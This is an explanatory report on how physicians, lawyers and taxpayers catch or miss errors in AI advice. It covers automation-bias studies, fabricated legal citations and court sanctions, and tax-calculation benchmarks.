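The students are a fairer comparison for the physicians because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues found that the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among participants who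 knew more about skin disease.

However, this classification can count people as deferential even if they ignore the AI. If the AI is wrong twice, a physician who ignores it and is right in 11.5% of cases would have a 78% chance of missing both cases and being counted as deferential. A layperson who ignores it and is right in 70% of cases would have a 9% chance. The students may therefore have appeared more deferential partly because they knew less, not because they trusted the AI more. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

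Reasoning ability seemed to matter as well as medical knowledge. Each additional point on a short test of reasoning puzzles was associated with a drop of 4.4 percentage points in the share of deferential participants, so a two-point difference in score was associated with a larger gap than that between physicians and students. Experience had a less consistent effect. In the detailed results, participants with 10 to 20 years' experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years did not differ clearly from the one-to-three-year group. Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes the physicians' resilience as rising directly with clinical experience.

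### Physicians who followed wrong advice

In other experiments, where physicians' accuracy without wrong advice was higher, wrong advice clearly lowered their scores. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

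The physicians with error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. Blinded reviewers scored the two groups' overall diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. Averages over all six cases understate the effect of an error, because the recommendations for three of the cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed recommendations were right in only about 62% of the other three. Some of them never opened the recommendations, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

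The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct recommendations helping physicians rather than wrong ones misleading them. All the physicians had 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the problem. It does show that the problem persisted despite training, access to other sources and more than 12 minutes per case.

Two other experiments, both of which I would give more weight on this point, compared wrong advice with no advice.

 

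*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

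A follow-up to the Pakistani trial suggests that physicians can catch more of these errors if something draws their attention to them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating gave them new evidence as well as a reason to look harder, and the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

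### How much experience helps

The clearest comparison of experience levels comes from an older breast-screening study. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

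| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Accuracy fell about two-fifths less for the very experienced radiologists than for the inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestion was right. A hospital with a very accurate AI would therefore see little difference between its junior and senior readers in everyday results, because they differ mainly in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

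These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so they too combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which is a high rate for a medical product. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to recognise.

Smaller studies suggest the same. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for the more senior residents. That would lower a 50% chance of being misled to about 8%, but with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also worked from written descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*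 found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and that trainees and fully trained clinicians relied on it in different ways.

Experience also reduced reliance among pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate at a rate of 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation, because an expert can give different estimates of the same image two weeks apart.

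With numerical estimates, people can accept part of the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Averaging two estimates is sensible when both contain random errors. But if the pathologist's 40% was correct, the final answer contains half of the AI's error.

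### Rejecting good advice

Physicians who trust their own diagnosis also reject correct AI advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about 33% of cases after they saw its prediction, though about 60% of them included the right disease among their three diagnoses.

An earlier trial found a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 physicians, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% while those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. Physicians spent 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, but the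 difference was not significant. The physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked questions too poor to get good answers.

The harm from rejecting right answers grows as the AI improves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI system's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 cases and the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 460, so in at least 340 cases the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI's prediction was right. They would have made fewer errors by accepting every prediction. The AI still helped, because the pathologists changed 477 diagnoses from wrong to right after seeing its prediction.

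Doctors can also be poor judges of which answers to distrust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in two AI systems with the accuracy of the systems' answers. For the system that could not use tools, the paper's counts imply that 27% of the answers physicians trusted were wrong and 53% of those they distrusted were right. Physicians judged the answers better when the system used tools and showed how it had used them. The title of another study of physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), indicates that AI can make physicians more accurate even when they trust it too much.

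### Order, time pressure and difficult cases

A doctor's own diagnosis works as a check on the AI only if the doctor forms it independently, and seeing the AI's answer first could prevent that. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the share of deferential participants was higher when they saw the AI's answer first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among laypeople and by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with about 19 physicians in each condition, 19 points amounts to three or four people. The order made no difference to participants' accuracy at the end of the experiment.

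Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The case for letting the doctor go first therefore rests more on how the comparison works than on a proven gain in accuracy. The comparison takes seconds only because the doctor has already taken the time to reach a diagnosis, so a hospital that requires this order loses much of the time AI could save.

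Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects laypeople less. The laypeople in the skin experiment answered first and still lost up to 21 points when the AI's predictions were wrong. They could compare the AI's prediction with their own first guess, but they had little reason to prefer that guess to a confident explanation.

Time pressure made experts rely more on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' study. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often when time was short, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Evidence from other fields is mixed, and some studies have found that people rely less on automation when in a hurry.

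Comparing the AI's advice with one's own diagnosis is a weaker check in difficult cases, because the doctor's diagnosis is less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, and that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong output more often. Deferring can still be the right choice in difficult cases. In the lung pathology trial, the AI improved accuracy most in the cases the researchers classed as difficult.

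Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to beat people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when a photograph contained unusual symptoms or unexpected features. An experienced doctor is therefore most useful as a check when the case is unusual in a way the doctor can recognise. When the signs are subtle, the doctor may be more likely to overrule a right answer than to catch a wrong one.

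Together, these studies suggest that expertise gives substantial but incomplete protection against wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell about two-fifths less among very experienced radiologists than among inexperienced ones, and physicians were somewhat less deferential than medical students. None of these studies gave laypeople and specialists the same task, so they don't measure the full difference between a patient and a specialist.

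## Law: looking up citations and testing the reasoning

Legal advice usually names the statutes and court decisions behind it, which gives a checker something to look up even if they have no opinion of their own. For each case cited in a court brief, they can ask whether it exists, is quoted accurately, supports the claim, is still good law, and applies in that court. They can also ask whether the brief leaves out a better authority. These checks get harder in roughly that order, from confirming that a case exists, which almost anyone can do, to noticing that a better one is missing, which usually takes a specialist.

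### Finding the case and the quotation

American lawyers cite a case by its name and its place in a printed series of reports. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. The case at that place in the reports is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, so a checker has to compare the names as well as look up the numbers. Neither step takes legal training, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool on CourtListener, its archive of American court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

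Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.23% from the best models of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The documents contained about 11 citations on average, so if fakes occurred at random, a GPT-5.1 document of that length would have a 53% chance of containing at least one. Fakes probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower the figure, but a lawyer can't tell in advance which ones.

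A lookup that finds nothing doesn't prove that a case is fake, because CourtListener, the free archive, is incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers and included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as fake. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding. If 5% of genuine cases were missing from the archive, a hypothetical figure, about 58% of failed lookups would involve fake cases at GPT-5.1's rate of fakes, but only 20% would at the 2024 rate.

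A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists by searching Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that this check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Even the paid databases have briefly included a fake case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and he attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake opinion's text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and removed it within days.

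A layperson can also check a quotation by opening the decision and searching for the words, but may not be able to check the page number, since free copies often lack the official page numbers. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. About a fifth of the opinions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the obstacle was often access to the source.

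### Reading the case

A real case may not support the claim it is cited for. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what someone suing for defamation must show. The case exists, but it contains no such rule.

Finding out what a court decided means reading the decision, which may run to dozens of pages, and separating the ruling from the arguments the decision merely reports. A lawyer in the field may already know the case, while a layperson can read the decision for free and still mistake a losing party's argument for the ruling.

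AI checkers can do some of this reading. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but across all types of error, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained errors, far more than the share of fakes in GPT-5.1's drafts, so false alarms could make up an even larger share of the flagged passages in practice. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the Opus 4.8 model, 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. With either system, someone who can read a judgment still has to check the flagged passages.

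Research tools that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still misread real ones. UNC Law Library cites an article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading tools of this type hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests date from 2024, so they don't show how often current products are wrong. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) points out that general fact-checking criteria can't always identify errors in legal answers, which makes a current rate harder to establish.

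### Is it still good law, and does it apply here?

In 2022 the Indian Supreme Court ruled that a 2018 change to the law on enforcing contracts did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. A checker who found the 2022 decision could confirm that it was genuine, that it was quoted accurately and that it supported the claim, but still rely on a ruling that no longer stands.

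Lawyers check whether a decision still stands with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Hicks notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Reading a citator also takes expertise, because a later court may have overturned one part of a decision but left the part that matters intact.

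A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute for checking its answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract cases in early 2026. In the two categories on contract formation, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. On ten cases about the 2018 changes and related remedies, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Across all 60 cases, the number of wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 was four for ChatGPT, nine for Perplexity and 19 for Meta AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated their confidence.

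Whether a court has to follow a decision depends on which court made it. An American state court, for example, does not have to follow another state's courts. Checking this requires no paid database. A lawyer does it almost without thinking, but a layperson may not know to do it.

Legal advice also depends on the facts, and laypeople may leave out the ones that matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates in China read about real civil cases for two minutes each, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The two groups' descriptions were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. With only 16 participants, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the law students may have found legal facts easier to remember. Clients describing their own disputes wouldn't have to memorise them,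 but would still have to know which details to mention.

### What the brief leaves out

According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey found in tests that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults could still have perfect citations. Hicks's table of mistakes and what catches them lists only "a lawyer who knows the client and the case" for a weak argument.

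Paid databases help a specialist search for a missing authority, but the specialist first has to suspect that one exists. Litigation has a partial safeguard, because the other side has good reason to look for cases the brief leaves out. A tenant who follows a chatbot's advice has no opponent looking for mistakes until the dispute reaches court.

### Laypeople judging legal advice

Laypeople will probably encounter more AI legal advice, since *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that newer chatbots provide significantly more of it than older ones. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) studied how people in Britain react to such advice in three experiments with 288 participants. ChatGPT-4o and three British lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, participants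 read nine answers from ChatGPT-4o and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

| | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, participants were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. In the third experiment, another 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a language model or a lawyer, and told the two apart better than chance.

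Neither result measures error detection, because neither rating depends on whether the advice was right. People may recognise ChatGPT by its style without knowing whether the law it cites applies. Preferring its answers would be sensible if they were better. The lawyers were unpaid and were asked to be brief, and one of them was an author of the paper, so their answers may not represent what a paying client would get.

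In one published example, someone asked about a council that had refused them permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT accepted that permission was necessary and suggested complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that limits on material or colour apply only in special cases such as conservation areas and listed buildings. Each participant saw only one of these answers, so those shown ChatGPT's would have had to notice without the lawyer's help that permission might not be needed.

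Other experiments come closer to measuring how people check legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial on debt-collection cases where the defendant had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant worked faster and more accurately, but they were using AI to check court papers rather than checking the AI's advice. The paper also summarises two earlier trials with law students. In one, 59 students wrote much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In the other, 206 students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries on their own brought no benefit.

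None of these results shows how often people catch errors in AI advice. No published experiment appears to have given lawyers, law students and laypeople the same flawed legal answers and counted how many errors each group found.

### The record of invented citations

Court records provide limited evidence from real cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was unconfirmed. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

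The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which analysed the database on 12 October 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. American entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

The worldwide count has fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible. Delays in recording cases may explain part of the fall. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 cases counted for the fourth quarter, so Charlotin was evidently still adding older decisions. Courts also rule on a brief some time after a lawyer files it,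 so some of this year's decisions concern briefs written with last year's software.

These figures can't show how good lawyers or laypeople are at catching errors. A fake citation enters the database only if the person filing the document misses it, someone else notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If h is the hit rate of the people filing, the number of entries is roughly

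drafts with a fake citation × (1 − h) × share of surviving fakes that reach the database

Only the number of entries is known. Suppose half of the filings with surviving fakes reach the database, so that the 587 entries involving American lawyers represent 1,174 such filings. If 10,000 drafts had contained fakes, the lawyers would have caught 88% of those drafts. If 2,000 had, they would have caught 41%. If only a tenth of the filings with surviving fakes reached the database, the lawyers would have caught 41% even with 10,000 drafts.

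The split between lawyers and self-represented people has the same problem. Nobody knows how many documents each group drafted with AI, and judges and opponents may examine the two groups' filings differently. Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October 2026, but Charlotin says his coverage of American cases is strong partly because court information is easier to obtain there.

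The database also covers errors that are easy to prove much better than those that are harder to check. An opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, whereas a misleading account of a real case may look like ordinary advocacy.

### Why lawyers did not look

Many of the 587 American entries involve lawyers who could have found the error with a single search. One explanation, based on the model of checking described earlier, is that someone who believes the tool almost never invents cases has little reason to look. According to Charlotin's summary, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, told a court that he had thought Google Bard was a "super-charged search engine". He sent three invented cases to his own lawyer, who filed them.

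Lawyers may trust products made for their profession more than general tools. In the appeal *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. In April 2026 the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

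Looking up one citation is quick, but a brief may contain many. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, and at two minutes each, just confirming that the cases exist would take over 33 hours. In several American cases, lawyers blamed a lack of time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Lawyers at these firms may have had fewer colleagues to share the checking, but without knowing how many small firms use AI, we can't tell whether they fail more often than large ones.

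Lawyers who work together may each assume that someone else has checked the citations. Cohen and his lawyers misunderstood who was responsible for verifying the cases. In a Delaware case covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute.

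Knowing about the risk doesn't guarantee a proper check either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a November 2026 ruling against a Delaware lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and training for over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He had fixed what was easy to check, but checking his descriptions of the cases would have required reading the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

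Coming across fabricated citations may prompt more checking than knowing the penalties for submitting them. In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated how often they verified at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. These ratings were self-reported, and the link could run the other way, since people who check more will find more fakes.

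More thorough checking would also use up some of the time that AI saves. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this often leaves lawyers with little net benefit.

### What lawyers must check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill quotes it, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". For court documents, lawyers must review the analysis as well as the citations, and correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina among the states with guidance directing lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients.

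Court rules on AI tend to focus on the easier checks. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A brief could meet that requirement and still rely on a weak argument or leave out the best case.

Other courts have considered requiring certificates. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes a rule under which lawyers and self-represented people would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt one. The Ninth Circuit has imposed certification as a penalty. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, it fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising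 before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. It also said that a lawyer who discovers an error must immediately tell the court and the other side and disclose the error's source.

The lawyer who signs a federal court filing is responsible for it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, with or without a certificate and regardless of which tool produced the citations.

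People without lawyers may face the same rules as lawyers while being much less able to follow them. In a 2024 Wisconsin appeal in Charlotin's database, a woman representing herself filed a brief citing cases that did not exist. The opposing side pointed this out and suggested that she had used AI. She did not respond to that suggestion, but her reply cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find either. The court told her that self-represented people are bound by the same rules as lawyers on appeal, then considered her arguments as best it could.

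## Tax: recalculating the answer and questioning its inputs

Anyone with tax software can recalculate a tax bill in minutes. But the user has to enter whether the taxpayer is married, where they live and which payments count as income, and the software produces an equally precise answer when those facts are wrong. Checking whether an AI applied the right rule to the right facts therefore takes knowledge of tax law.

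More people now face this task. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) cites an Adobe survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier.

### A correct sum for the wrong taxpayer

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information and calculating the return. Software companies have automated the calculation with "tax engines", which follow fixed rules and always give the same result for the same inputs. The taxpayer or an accountant still does the first two steps.

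Suppose an unmarried American earned $47,900 in 2024. She tells a chatbot that she is single and asks how much federal income tax she owes. The chatbot subtracts the $14,600 standard deduction for a single person, which leaves $33,300. The official tax table gives a tax of $3,767 for that amount. Tax software would give the same figure for the same facts.

But her ten-year-old daughter lives with her and she pays all the household's costs, so she can probably file as a "head of household", a status for unmarried people who support a relative at home. Her standard deduction would then be $21,900, her taxable income $26,000 and her tax $2,792. She would save $975, before counting any credits for the child.

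A tax preparer routinely asks about children, but the taxpayer had no reason to think that "single" was the wrong filing status. Checking the chatbot's arithmetic line by line would have found no errors. According to Bock and colleagues, filing status alone affects thousands of later calculations on the main tax form.

She may also never learn that she overpaid. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot may never mention a credit or deduction if the user doesn't know they might qualify for it.

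Looking up the rule helps only if the taxpayer interprets it correctly. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts & Informal Tax Guidance*, studied how non-experts interpret tax guidance written for them and found that some of their misconceptions differed from what legal experts might expect. A taxpayer who asks the tax authority's own chatbot may also get a wrong answer. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports that such errors from chatbots run by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could lead people to file incorrect returns.

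### The GPT-4 demonstration of 2023

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream on 14 March 2023, the presenter used it to work out a couple's tax. He pasted in about 16 pages of tax law and a short description of Alice and Bob, who filed jointly and earned $36,991 and $41,990 in 2018. GPT-4 showed its steps and calculated that they owed $10,597.68. The correct figure was $6,216.72, and the tax lawyer Libin Zhang pointed out the mistake in an article that June.

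In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) traced the error to the text the presenter had pasted in. The text came from SARA, a dataset they had published in 2020 to test AI on simplified tax law. To shorten the law, they had cut the provision containing the lower tax rates for 2018 to 2025.

GPT-4 correctly deducted $24,000 from the couple's income, leaving $54,981. At the old rates, 15% on the first $36,900 and 28% on the rest, the tax is $10,597.68. At the actual 2018 rates, 10% on the first $19,050 and 12% on the rest, it is $6,216.72. A viewer who repeated GPT-4's calculation on a calculator would have got the same wrong answer. SARA's answer key also gave $10,598, which is apparently why OpenAI thought GPT-4 was right. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues restored the missing provision, GPT-4 gave the correct figure.

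They also gave GPT-4 all 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax. It came within $1 of the right answer in 31 cases and was off by at least 10% in 22. In all 22, GPT-4 had misread the law, for example by denying a personal exemption in years when it still applied. They found no arithmetic errors in those cases.

Arithmetic can be less reliable on longer calculations. When Bock and colleagues gave four models from 2025 all the inputs for 51 fairly simple federal returns, the best model got fewer than a third completely right. Most of the attempted returns contained a calculation error. The models also often applied percentage rates where the IRS requires its lookup table, which put the tax off by a few dollars. Tax software would catch both kinds of error.

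### Turning the rules into a program

Having the model write a program instead of calculating the tax itself can make the answer easier to check. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, asked models to translate the law and the taxpayer's facts into Prolog, a programming language made of rules and facts. Separate software then calculated the tax. In another version, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts, using five similar cases as examples.

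An auditor can inspect such a program to see exactly which facts and rules produced the answer, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But reading Prolog takes training. A taxpayer might be able to check a plain-English list of the facts in the program, but could still fail to notice that one is missing.

The system abstains, leaving the case to a tax professional, if the program fails to run properly or takes more than ten seconds. A stricter version also abstains unless two separate attempts give the same amount.

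Jurayj and colleagues then priced each outcome:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the full amount overpaid.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct amount, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- A smaller understatement costs nothing.
- An abstention costs $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.

The average over all cases is the break-even price, the least a company could charge if it paid for its system's errors. The table shows results for the 100 SARA cases.

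| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 translates only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1's direct answer must match its program, with the law already translated | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

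A system that always abstained would cost $270 per case, so by this measure GPT-5's direct answers were no better than always abstaining. Although 76% of them were right, a few large errors can outweigh many correct returns. The GPT-4.1 system made no errors but was expensive because it abstained in more than half of the cases.

Requiring two attempts to agree reduced GPT-5's errors from nine to six but raised the price from $15.78 to $29.28. Abstentions account for the whole increase, because the six errors cost as much in total under the pricing formula as the nine did, $228. With only 100 cases, the difference in price could be due to chance.

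The formula treats every large underpayment as if the IRS will find it, and every small one as if it costs nothing. More importantly for checking, SARA's cases state all the relevant facts, and its creators edited the law to remove ambiguity. The low prices therefore don't include the cost of finding out what the taxpayer forgot to mention.

### How often current systems get tax right

Recent models calculate returns better, but still make many mistakes without a tax engine. In tests by Han, Takashima and colleagues (*Law and Order*, 2026), GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right when given the complete inputs, and 66% when it could also search the web. Without search, it still filled in 83% of the individual boxes correctly. One wrong figure can make every figure that depends on it wrong, so a return can be wrong even if most of its boxes are right.

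Han and colleagues also had GPT-6 turn the tax forms and their instructions into a program, then correct the program wherever its results differed from sample returns. The finished program got 100% of the test returns right. This makes recalculation a very strong check, though the software used for comparison can be wrong too. When the researchers used formal proofs to compare 50 pieces of another model's program with a reference version, they found seven differences, one of which came from an error in the reference.

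Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests whether AI can also gather the facts. The model has to get some of the information by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting every key field right in 64.0% of cases. *TaxLab* breaks the errors down by tax topic, so readers can't tell how many came from a question the model failed to ask.

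Corporate tax shows a similar split between calculation and judgement. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, the best score was 88% for calculations and 71% for a category that includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. AI therefore does worse on the part of the work that is hardest for a layperson to check. The best model met every requirement on only 49% of questions.

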